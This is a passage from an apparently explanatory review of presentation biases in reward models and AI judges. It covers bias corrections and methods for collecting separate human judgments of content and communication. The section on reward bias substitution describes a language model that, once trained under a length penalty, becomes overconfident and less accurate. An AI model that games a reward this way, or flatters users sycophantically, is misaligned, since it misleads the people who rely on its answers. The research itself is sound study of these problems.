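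Prompting judges to be conservative about accepting answers raised their rejection of wrong answers by 25% in relative terms, and prompting them to work out their own answer first raised it by 13%. The effect varied by judge. The conservative instruction raised one judge's rejection rate by 22.7 percentage points and lowered another's by one point.

Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation, although Luna accepted more wrong answers with explanations on a separate set of images. The proprietary models ran with their built-in reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so the main results may understate how well they could perform with more reasoning.

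### Editing the activity inside a reward model

Developers have tried to remove the effect of presentation from a reward model's scores after training. Each layer of the model produces long lists of numbers as it processes an answer, and a final step turns the last list into a score. If part of these numbers varies with length or formatting, developers can try to cancel that part.

Fein and colleagues did this with a single direction for each bias. For length, they averaged the final list of numbers for wordy right answers, did the same for concise ones, and took the difference. If $p$ is that difference, scaled to length 1, and $h$ is the list for a new answer, the correction is

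$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

For example, suppose $h = (3, 4)$ and the length direction is $p = (1, 0)$. The correction removes the 3 and leaves $(0, 4)$. If the final step adds half the first number to the second, the score falls from 5.5 to 4.

This correction reduced the length and hesitation biases, and the position bias in some models. It worked less well on sycophancy, because lowering agreement with users who were wrong also lowered agreement with users who were right. In a test closer to practical use, each reward model chose the best of 64 answers to a maths problem. Correcting for length raised the average accuracy of the chosen answers only slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

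Shinoda and colleagues edited individual neurons, the small computing units inside a reward model. They used 500 examples to find neurons whose activity rose or fell with an answer's length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or words repeated from the question. When the model scored a new answer, they set each of these neurons to its median activity over the examples. They call this a causal intervention because it estimates how the scores would compare if two answers were alike in those five respects. Less than 2% of the neurons needed editing.

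The effect on RM-Bench was slight. The hard score rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for one reward model and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for the other. The researchers also trained language models on preferences from the edited reward models, and these generally won more comparisons on the AlpacaEval test. But GPT-4 Turbo judged those comparisons, so the gains reflect one model's preferences and don't show that the answers were more often right.

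SteerRM uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Sun and colleagues made 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one formatted and one plain. They looked for features that were consistently more active on the formatted version, set the top ten to zero and rebuilt the activity from the rest. One related feature responded to the asterisks that mark bold text.

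Across six reward models, this raised the hard score by 7.3 points on average, lowered the easy score by 5.1 and lowered the normal score by 1.0. Sun and colleagues also tried the cruder method of subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain answers directly from the activity. One model's hard score then rose from 47% to 82%, but its easy score fell from 89% to 21% and its normal score from 75% to 54%. The model now preferred plain answers and was much worse at judging content.

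Sun and colleagues conclude that separating the features first is necessary. But their crude method is harsher than Fein and colleagues' correction. It subtracts the same amount from every answer at several layers, while Fein and colleagues remove only as much of the length direction as each answer contains, and only at the last layer.

### Choosing a correction for each dataset

A preference for length may matter in one set of questions and a preference for confidence in another. Liu and colleagues' method, BiasReducer, therefore prepares several corrections and chooses among them for each new dataset.

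First, it trains a network similar to a sparse autoencoder and assigns one of its features to each named attribute, such as length, confidence or sycophancy. The network learns what each feature should represent from natural differences between answers and from deliberate rewrites, such as longer or shorter versions of the same answer for the length feature.

It then finds the direction $C$ in the reward model's activity that varies with the attribute, and edits the weights $w$ that produce the final score:

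$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C.$$

(The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) When $\lambda = 1$, the score no longer depends on activity in that direction. BiasReducer uses the $\lambda$ that changes scores most without reducing accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than a fixed amount.

The method needs no votes on the answers in a new dataset. It ranks the attributes once by how closely each one follows the reward and again by how much correcting it would change the scores. It then adds the two ranks and starts with the attributes that have the lowest totals. If length ranked first and second, for a total of 3, and confidence ranked third and first, for a total of 4, the method would correct length first.

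The version that combines several corrections raised the average hard score across five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8%. It also did 18.0 points better on a set of Arena votes in which style favored the answer the voter rejected, though the answer the voter chose wasn't necessarily right.

The main results omit the easy and normal scores. A method can raise the hard score just by reversing the bias. Shinoda and colleagues tested a length correction that did this, raising one model's hard score from 49.8% to 80.1% while lowering its easy score from 88.4% to 59.6%. BiasReducer's limit on lost accuracy should prevent the worst reversals, but the hard score alone is not enough to confirm this.

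The selection rule also fails to separate attributes that wrongly influence the reward from those that merely influence it strongly. If the longer answers in a new dataset were better because they contained needed detail, the rule could still select the length correction first.

### Giving some training pairs more weight

Wang and colleagues instead gave each preference pair in the training data a new weight and retrained the reward model, a method they call *patterning*. They chose the weights by estimating how each pair affected performance on the easy, normal and hard parts of RM-Bench.

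They did this by sampling many slightly altered versions of the trained reward model. Suppose the versions with a low loss on a particular training pair also tend to have a low loss on hard comparisons. Giving that pair more weight should then improve the hard score. The estimate, called a *susceptibility*, is

$$\chi = -\operatorname{Cov}(\phi,\; \ell - L),$$

where $\phi$ is the loss on one part of RM-Bench, $\ell$ is the loss on the training pair, $L$ is the average training loss, and the covariance runs over the sampled versions. A negative value means that more weight on the pair should reduce $\phi$.

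The researchers then calculated the weights that should make the model perform worse on easy comparisons and better on hard ones. The drop on easy comparisons was intended, because a model that has been using style as a shortcut should get some of them wrong when it stops.

The results appear below with those of the other corrections for which all three scores were reported. "Three targets" means one for each level of difficulty, and "fifteen targets" means one for each of five question types at each level.

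| Correction | Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shinoda and colleagues, neurons | GRM (2B) | 86.7 → 86.2 | 71.5 → 71.9 | 45.7 → 47.6 |
| Shinoda and colleagues, neurons | FsfairX (7B) | 88.4 → 89.0 | 75.7 → 75.7 | 49.8 → 49.0 |
| Sun and colleagues, SteerRM | Skywork (8B) | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, three targets | Gemma 2 (9B) | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 |
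| Wang and colleagues, fifteen targets | Gemma 2 (9B) | 87.6 → 82.0 | 70.6 → 71.2 | 42.4 → 52.6 |

These corrections can reduce the influence of style, but they don't make a reward model noticeably better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With three targets, the gap between easy and hard scores shrank from 45 points to 17, while overall accuracy stayed at about 66%. Normal scores barely change in any row.

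Wang and colleagues' three-target weights badly damaged performance on safety questions that a chatbot should answer, and the researchers traced most of the damage to a small group of training pairs. The weights also worked on smaller and larger Gemma models without recalculation, and partly on a Llama model. However, the researchers used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure the gains. On a different test, RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 1.4 points with three targets and by 4.3 with fifteen.

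### A judge that sorts the differences first

Most of these corrections start from a list of unwanted features. The RIGHTDIFF model of Chen and colleagues is a reward model that writes out its reasoning, and it sorts the differences between two answers before choosing one. It labels each difference as material or immaterial, turns the material ones into criteria, compares the answers on each criterion and only then names a winner. (A later section covers criteria that people write.)

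During the final stage of training, the model gets no reward for a wrong verdict. It gets more for a right verdict if the differences and criteria it gives match a reference list, so a model that chose the right winner and fully matched three of four reference points would get 0.75. This discourages it from reaching the right verdict for an irrelevant reason, such as length. The reference list came from another language model, though, and the researchers kept only examples in which that model's verdict matched the original preference label.

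The definition of "material" is better suited to polished errors than to good answers that are unclear. It covers factual accuracy, sound reasoning and following instructions, but normally excludes style. The advice to the driver is accurate, so its jargon might not count against it at all. The judge would then rate the content correctly, but its rating would not reflect the communication failure.

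### When one bias replaces another

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers is not enough, because a language model trained on its scores will write new answers. Suppose a reward model gives a long, careful answer 5 points, a short, careful one 3.5 and a short, overconfident one 4. Training favours the long, careful answer. A developer then takes 2 points off long answers, so the scores become 3, 3.5 and 4. This removes the preference for length, but training now favours the overconfident answer. The reward model was already biased towards confidence, but that bias mattered less when length earned more points. The paper calls this *reward bias substitution*.

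The researchers showed this in an experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model. A Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored its answers, and they subtracted a penalty of $\lambda \times \text{tokens}/100$ from each score, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8. With $\lambda$ at 8, a 200-token answer lost 16 points. They repeated each setting four times.

As the penalty rose from 0 to 8, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, and its sycophancy didn't clearly change. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

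The mechanism is less certain. Hedging takes words, and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher, so a length penalty could easily produce overconfident answers. Shorter answers may also leave less room for reasoning, which could account for some of the lost accuracy.

The researchers also prove that no score from a fixed test set can reliably reveal the problem, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer in it. They classify the possible results of a correction by what happens after training.

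| True quality of the new answers | Other biases unchanged | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No useful effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test set the same and changes only the language model that training starts from. The starting model matters because training multiplies the odds of an answer according to its reward. In the simplest setting, a half-point advantage in reward multiplies the odds by about 1.65. A language model that gives overconfident answers 40% of the time would then give them 52% of the time, but one that gives them 0.1% of the time would reach only about 0.2%. The test scores would be identical because the reward model is the same.

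Published corrections can fail in this way. Lamparth and colleagues retested a method that adjusts scores for length. With all questions pooled, it cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But reward models are usually used to compare answers to the same question, and within individual questions the four newer models now favoured shorter answers. For three of them, the link between length and reward was stronger than before the correction. Lamparth and colleagues also retested the single-direction correction from *One Bias After Another*, a paper that Fein and Lamparth led together, and it improved results for four of five reward models.

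The researchers reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward models and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. They recommend using a corrected reward model to select or train answers from at least two different language models, then measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy. Liu and colleagues trained language models with BiasReducer and checked their answers for quality, unnecessary length and sycophancy, but not for confidence, which rose in the Llama experiment.

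The proof shows that substitution can go unnoticed, but not how often it happens. It relies on constructed cases. The only full training experiment used one small language model, one reward model and a crude penalty, and a correction fitted to the reward model's actual bias might do less harm. The researchers acknowledge that their recommended checks cover only the features on the list. The list does not include whether a reader can follow the answer, so a penalty that shortened answers by cutting explanations could make them harder to understand and still pass.

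## Ways to get separate judgments from people

Most of the corrections in the previous section change a reward model after people have voted, but developers can also change how they collect the votes. Adding a question about accuracy isn't enough, since Wu and Aji's crowd workers answered it much as they answered the overall question. Researchers have tried changing what raters read, what they record and who rates the outputs, and some have adjusted the scores afterwards.

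### Breaking answers into claims

To compare two long answers, a rater has to remember the first while reading the second. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface meant to make this easier by breaking each answer into short claims. GPT-4 splits every sentence into statements that each carry one piece of information, keeping the original words as far as possible. Another model scores how relevant each claim is to the question, and the interface shows less relevant claims in paler grey. Lines connect similar claims in the two answers, and raters can still read the full text.

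The researchers recruited 160 native English speakers. Each compared five pairs of answers with this interface and five with an ordinary side-by-side display. Their choices matched the reference choice 66.3% of the time with the claims and 61.6% without, which is about one extra match in every 21 comparisons. Comparisons with the claims took 18 seconds longer on average.

The gain was 6.4 points among less certain participants. But this group included 138 of the 160 participants, because Shi and colleagues left out only those who rated their certainty at 5 out of 5. Participants gave these ratings after making their choices, so the interface may have affected who counted as less certain.

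The reference choices were preferences that Anthropic had collected from crowd workers. If one of those workers had preferred the readable but mistaken advice to top up the tank with diesel, a participant who used the list of claims to spot the mistake would have counted as inaccurate. The study therefore shows that participants agreed slightly more often with earlier raters, but not necessarily that they judged content better. Planting errors in the responses would have provided a firmer standard.

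Shi and colleagues also used only ten pairs of answers. They had removed questions that needed specialist knowledge and pairs that differed in length by more than 30 words, so the gain may not hold for technical advice or for comparisons between a long answer and a short one.

Breaking an answer into a list of claims removes its layout and most of its tone, so a rater who prefers answer A in full but answer B as a list is probably responding to presentation. No participant in Shi and colleagues' study judged the same pair both ways, so their data don't allow that comparison. Shi and colleagues say the interface doesn't suit judgments of tone, style or coherence.

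Splitting a response into single claims also leaves some unclear wording unchanged. "Petrol admixture degrades the lubricity" is already a single claim, and the driver would find it just as baffling in a list. Splitting can also change what a sentence means. A model could split "Don't start the engine until a mechanic has drained the tank" into "Don't start the engine" and "A mechanic has drained the tank", the second of which is false.

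### Rewriting every answer in the same style

Another approach is to put every answer in the same style before anyone grades its content. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) did this in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, for the first review of the research proposals that other researchers later carried out. The human and AI writers followed one template, with fields for the problem, the method, a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote every proposal in a common style, and was instructed not to change the content.

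In a small check, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI proposals from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Si also read every human proposal to confirm that the rewrite had kept its content. These precautions are useful, but hiding who wrote a proposal doesn't make all proposals equally clear. The AI proposals averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902, and a rewrite that kept all the content probably left much of that difference. Reviewers also complained that some AI proposals were too vague to judge, which a rewrite can't fix without adding content.

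Si and colleagues wanted to keep style from affecting the scores, so they had reviewers score only the rewritten proposals. To estimate how much presentation lowered an answer's score, researchers would need to have both versions scored and subtract the original's score from the rewritten version's.

The good advice in jargon (5 for content and 1 for presentation) and the readable bad advice (1 and 5) both averaged 3. If the common style always earns 4 for presentation and the rewriter doesn't change the content, the good advice rises to 4.5 and the bad advice falls to 2.5. The method then separates two answers that had looked equally good, but the rewriter may change the content.

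| Original answer | What the rewriter does to the advice | Score before | Score after | Estimated cost of presentation | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice in jargon | Keeps it | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Bad advice in plain words | Keeps it | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Good advice in jargon | Drops the warning about the engine | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Bad advice in plain words | Corrects it | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

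(A negative cost means that the original wording earned more than the common style does.) In the third row, the lost warning cuts the content score from 5 to 2, which cancels the gain from clearer wording. In the last row, the rewriter raises the content score from 1 to 5, and dangerous advice looks like good advice that needed an editor. In general,

$$\text{after} - \text{before} = 0.5 \times \text{change in presentation} + 0.5 \times \text{change in content},$$

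so the estimate is right only when the content hasn't changed.

Both mistakes are likely. A language model that has accurate information about diesel engines may correct the advice without being asked, and one that doesn't may misread the jargon. The risk is greater when the original is harder to understand, because a rewriter has to decide what an ambiguous sentence means before restating it clearly. A mechanic could catch many of these changes by comparing the claims in the two versions.

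The two versions also need different raters, since anyone who has read the plain one will understand the jargon in the other. Testing even one answer this way takes many raters. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and ten people score each version, the standard error of the difference is about 0.45 points. That is small enough to detect a drop of 1.5 points between versions, but not a drop of half a point. Reducing the standard error to 0.25 would take 32 raters per version.

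### Rubrics that keep accuracy and communication apart

A rubric replaces the general question "How good is this?" with a list of specific ones. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test chatbots on health questions, uses rubrics. A grader marks each criterion as met or not met, and each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points.

*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that every HealthBench criterion belongs to one of five categories: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following. Communication quality covers structure, a suitable technical level and whether the intended user would easily understand the answer. Here is how a similar rubric might treat the diesel answers.

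| Invented criterion | Category | Points | Good advice in jargon | Bad advice in plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her not to start the engine | Accuracy | +10 | Met | Not met |
| Encourages her to drive home | Accuracy | −10 | Not met | Met |
| Uses words an ordinary driver knows | Communication quality | +5 | Not met | Met |

The answer full of jargon scores 10 for accuracy and 0 for communication, and the readable answer with bad advice scores −10 and 5. A developer who keeps the two scores separate can see that the first answer needs rewriting and the second needs better advice. The totals alone, 10 and −5, don't show why each answer falls short.

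The method depends on graders agreeing about whether an answer meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. Each case was one answer and one criterion, and nearly all cases had exactly two graders. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two people who ticked boxes at random at that rate would have split on about 35%. That puts the physicians' kappa, or agreement beyond chance, a little under 0.4. (OpenAI's own report puts agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%, probably on a stricter measure, and says its model grader agreed with them about equally well.)

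Borgohain and Mariathas don't say whether physicians agreed more about accuracy than about communication. They found that the category labels barely helped explain individual verdicts. But each criterion belongs to only one category, and their statistical model already had a term for each criterion, which would have accounted for any difference between categories.

They found a clearer pattern in the users' questions. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the question was ambiguous or left out needed context, compared with 13.2% when there was no uncertainty and 13.4% when the uncertainty was purely medical. Graders who don't know what the user needed have to guess, and they may guess differently. Still, this explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so clearer questions would leave most of it.

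Another weakness of HealthBench's communication criteria is that physicians have to predict whether patients with far less medical knowledge would understand an answer. A physician may be so used to a word like "contraindicated" that she doesn't notice it.

### What extra questions cost

Scoring criteria separately takes raters more time. If every question takes equally long, then in the time raters need to give 1,200 answers one overall verdict each, they could give two scores each to 600 answers or twelve scores each to 100.

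*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the extra detail makes up for the smaller number of examples. The study used about 5,000 images that AI models had made from written prompts. Each image had been rated by nine people for how well it satisfied them. One reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. Others first predicted up to 12 attributes, such as whether the image was distorted or matched the objects in the prompt, and then combined those predictions into a rating.

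The direct reward model predicted people's ratings of new images better than the models trained on more detailed feedback, even when all the models trained on the same number of images. The gap was wider when the models had the same budget, because the extra labels cost money.

However, AI models supplied the attribute labels, which may not have matched what people saw in the images. The researchers may also have chosen attributes that people didn't care about. To test whether the choice mattered, they created an artificial task in which a fixed rule based on three attributes decided whether an image was good. A reward model trained on those three attributes did better than one trained only on the verdicts. Adding other attributes made little difference, but training on the wrong ones made performance much worse.

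Collins and colleagues also asked people to compare images that the two kinds of reward model had picked. The table shows some of the questions.

| Question | Raters unsure | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Which is better overall? | 49.5% | 52.7 seconds |
| Which is more distorted? | 31.3% | 56.1 seconds |
| Which is more captivating? | 62.5% | 20.2 seconds |
| Which is funnier? | 98.6% | 12.8 seconds |

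All eight attribute questions took 186 seconds, about three and a half times as long as the overall question. Asking which image is funnier takes 13 seconds and yields almost no useful information when neither is funny. A question about clarity could be equally wasteful for AI answers that everyone understands.

The study measured how well reward models predict overall satisfaction, which is a different aim from finding out why answers fail. Overall verdicts may well be the cheapest way to predict other overall verdicts, even if they don't show whether the problem was jargon or bad advice. A developer could also use the budget for 1,200 verdicts to collect overall scores for 1,000 answers and separate content and communication scores for another 100.

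### Checking that the rater understood

Raters can properly score an answer's content only if they understand it. If the form has no option for saying they don't, they have to guess, and the guess looks the same as a judgment.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) describes a form that asks raters first whether they can interpret a chatbot's response, and then whether its source supports it. Some answers let raters skip later questions, so they don't have to check a response against its source if they can't understand it. In ordinary ratings, an option such as "I could not tell what it claims" would also let raters report that a response is unclear without judging its content.

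Analysts have to keep those responses separate. Suppose 20 drivers read the advice in jargon, and 4 call it right, 2 call it wrong and 14 can't tell what it claims. A developer who counts "can't tell" as rejection, as Wen and colleagues counted "unsure", would record that 80% of drivers rejected sound advice. But only 2 of the 6 drivers who thought they understood it called it wrong.

Giving raters the option to say they didn't understand an answer catches only confusion that they notice. A driver who takes "moderate-load operation" in bad advice to mean "only carry light luggage" would think she had understood. Some raters might also choose the option to avoid reading a long answer, so a developer would need to include a few clear answers and check who claims not to understand them.

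Asking raters to restate the answer before they score it could uncover misreadings they don't notice. The driver might write, "It says to drive gently and fill up soon", and someone who knows what the answer meant could see that she had misread it. Asking what she would do next is better than asking what the answer said, because she could copy out "evacuation of the tank" without understanding it. Restating also makes people read more carefully than they would at the roadside, so it may miss some failures that would happen in real use.

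No published study appears to have tested whether restating an answer helps raters separate content from communication. Rating studies often include "comprehension checks", but these usually test whether raters understand the task, not whether they understand each answer. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), raters practised on up to ten examples with explained answers, and the researchers kept data only from people who passed at least 75% of further examples with a clear right choice. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes a similar screen. Someone could pass either screen and then misread the next answer. Even after screening in the first study, agreement on the best of three responses was only 67%.

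*ReLay* (2026) comes closer, because it tests whether people understood the text they rated. Participants read a plain-language summary of medical research, answered questions about its content and rated it on nine scales. GPT-4o wrote ten candidate questions for each research abstract, and medical annotators chose four about the study's purpose and results. Some questions required more than recall. Researchers can use the answers and ratings together to look for people who rated a summary as clear but got its main finding wrong.

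In another version of the experiment, participants first asked a chatbot at least three questions, and it then wrote each of them a personalized summary. This resembles letting a rater ask a follow-up question before scoring. If the driver could ask what lubricity means and then saw that the advice was sound, her first low score would have reflected the wording. But the reply might also add something the original answer lacked, such as the cost of draining a tank. Likewise, participants in *ReLay* who talked to the chatbot read a different summary, so a difference in understanding could come from the conversation or from the new text.

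### Correcting for harsh and lenient raters

Some raters give low scores to everything, and others rarely use the ends of the scale. Exam boards have long used statistical models to correct for such habits. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied one of these, the many-facet Rasch model, to human ratings of AI summaries:

$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_{jk}.$$

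The left side is the log-odds that rater $j$ gives answer $n$ a score of $k$ rather than $k-1$ on scale $i$. The quality of the answer is $\theta_n$, the difficulty of scoring well on that scale is $\delta_i$, and the rater's severity is $\rho_j$. The last term, $\tau_{jk}$, is that rater's reluctance to raise a score from $k-1$ to $k$, which captures habits such as avoiding the top score.

Suppose an answer has a quality of 2, and both the scale's difficulty and the step from 3 to 4 are 0.5. For a harsh rater with a severity of 1, the right side is $2 - 0.5 - 1 - 0.5 = 0$, so a 4 is as likely as a 3. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the right side is 1.5, so a 4 is about 4.5 times as likely as a 3. Under the model, a 3 from the lenient rater is therefore a sign of lower quality than a 3 from the harsh one.

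The data were 6,312 ratings OpenAI had collected for research on summarising news articles. Fifteen raters scored summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models, on factual accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. T5 scored highest among the language models in the raw averages. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the human-written summaries.

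Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had looked good only because lenient raters scored them. But most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they were given, so a harsh rater would have lowered every system's average by a similar amount. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model to each system separately because a version covering all the systems together wouldn't work. The quality scores may therefore not share a common zero point, which may partly explain the change in ranking. They describe the results as a proof of concept.

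The correction may also have little to correct. In HealthBench, differences in leniency between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts.

A severity correction can't recover a distinction that raters never made. Suppose a harsh rater gives 2 for content and 2 for writing to both the good advice in jargon and the readable bad advice. Adding a point to each score to correct for his severity makes all four 3, and the answers still look identical.

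This version of the Rasch model wouldn't reveal the distinction even if raters had made it, because it gives each answer a single quality, $\theta_n$, across all four scales. This treats accuracy and coherence as signs of the same thing. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish checked this assumption and found that it held approximately. The four scales had an average internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.85, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59 between one scale and another. That is reassuring for their purpose, but it could be a warning sign for someone who wants separate judgments, since a halo effect would also make the scales correlate. Researchers could give each answer two qualities, one for content and one for communication, but they would still need raters whose scores differed because the content and communication differed in quality.

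### Experts and written critiques

Expert raters can recognise faults that others miss, and they may also be better at judging qualities separately. In the 2024 review of research proposals, 79 researchers spent about 32 minutes on each proposal and gave separate scores with written reasons. Their overall scores correlated at 0.85 with excitement but at only 0.10 with feasibility, so an overall score alone would have revealed almost nothing about feasibility. If the researchers had scored only from a general impression, their feasibility scores would probably have risen with their overall scores. However, exciting ideas may really be harder to carry out, which could hide such a halo effect.

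Reviewers still often disagreed when they gave separate scores. Si and colleagues used half the reviewers to pick out the best and worst quarters of the proposals, and the other half agreed with those picks 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement on the same measure was 66% for papers at a leading AI conference in 2021, where reviewers could see results.

The 2025 follow-up gave experts more material to judge. Si and colleagues showed 58 reviewers the code and paper from each finished project, and the reviewers spent an average of 52 minutes on each review. One proposal never reached review. The researcher assigned to it found it so vague that they had to invent the details of the method, and the organisers dropped the project. Trying to carry out the proposal revealed missing details that a reviewer can easily overlook.

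*To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* (2020) warns that a judge who sees an incomplete answer on its own may "mentally fill in what was left unsaid", and recommends showing a more complete answer beside it. The risk is probably greatest for experts, because they have the most knowledge to fill gaps with. For example, a mechanic who reads "evacuation of the tank" fills in the phone call to the breakdown service without noticing that the answer never mentioned it.

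Experts are expensive, so a developer might give ordinary raters a critique written by a language model. The critique lists possible faults, and the rater checks each one before scoring. The critique could also label each fault as content or communication, so that "wrong advice about dilution" lowers the content score and "never explains lubricity" lowers the communication score.

Early results gave little reason to trust models with this kind of judgment. In the 2024 study, the best of five model-based evaluators matched the experts' ranking of research proposals 53.3% of the time, and three of the other four did no better than chance. Kirgis and colleagues' 2026 study is more encouraging, since AI reviewers raised many of the same objections to its two AI-written papers as the human reviewers did. But the study didn't test whether reading the AI reviews would improve anyone's ratings.

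A critique can also create the bias it is meant to remove. Hosking and colleagues found signs that raters who look for particular errors give them more weight in the overall score. A plausible but false objection might lead a rater to reject sound advice, much as plausible explanations led Cai and colleagues' model judges to accept wrong answers. Shi and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in their interface, where a model selects which claims to fade.

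Researchers could measure how much critiques help and mislead raters by planting faults in some answers and false objections in some critiques, then giving the critiques to only half the raters. They would need to count faulty answers accepted and sound answers rejected separately, because critiques might make raters suspicious of every answer.
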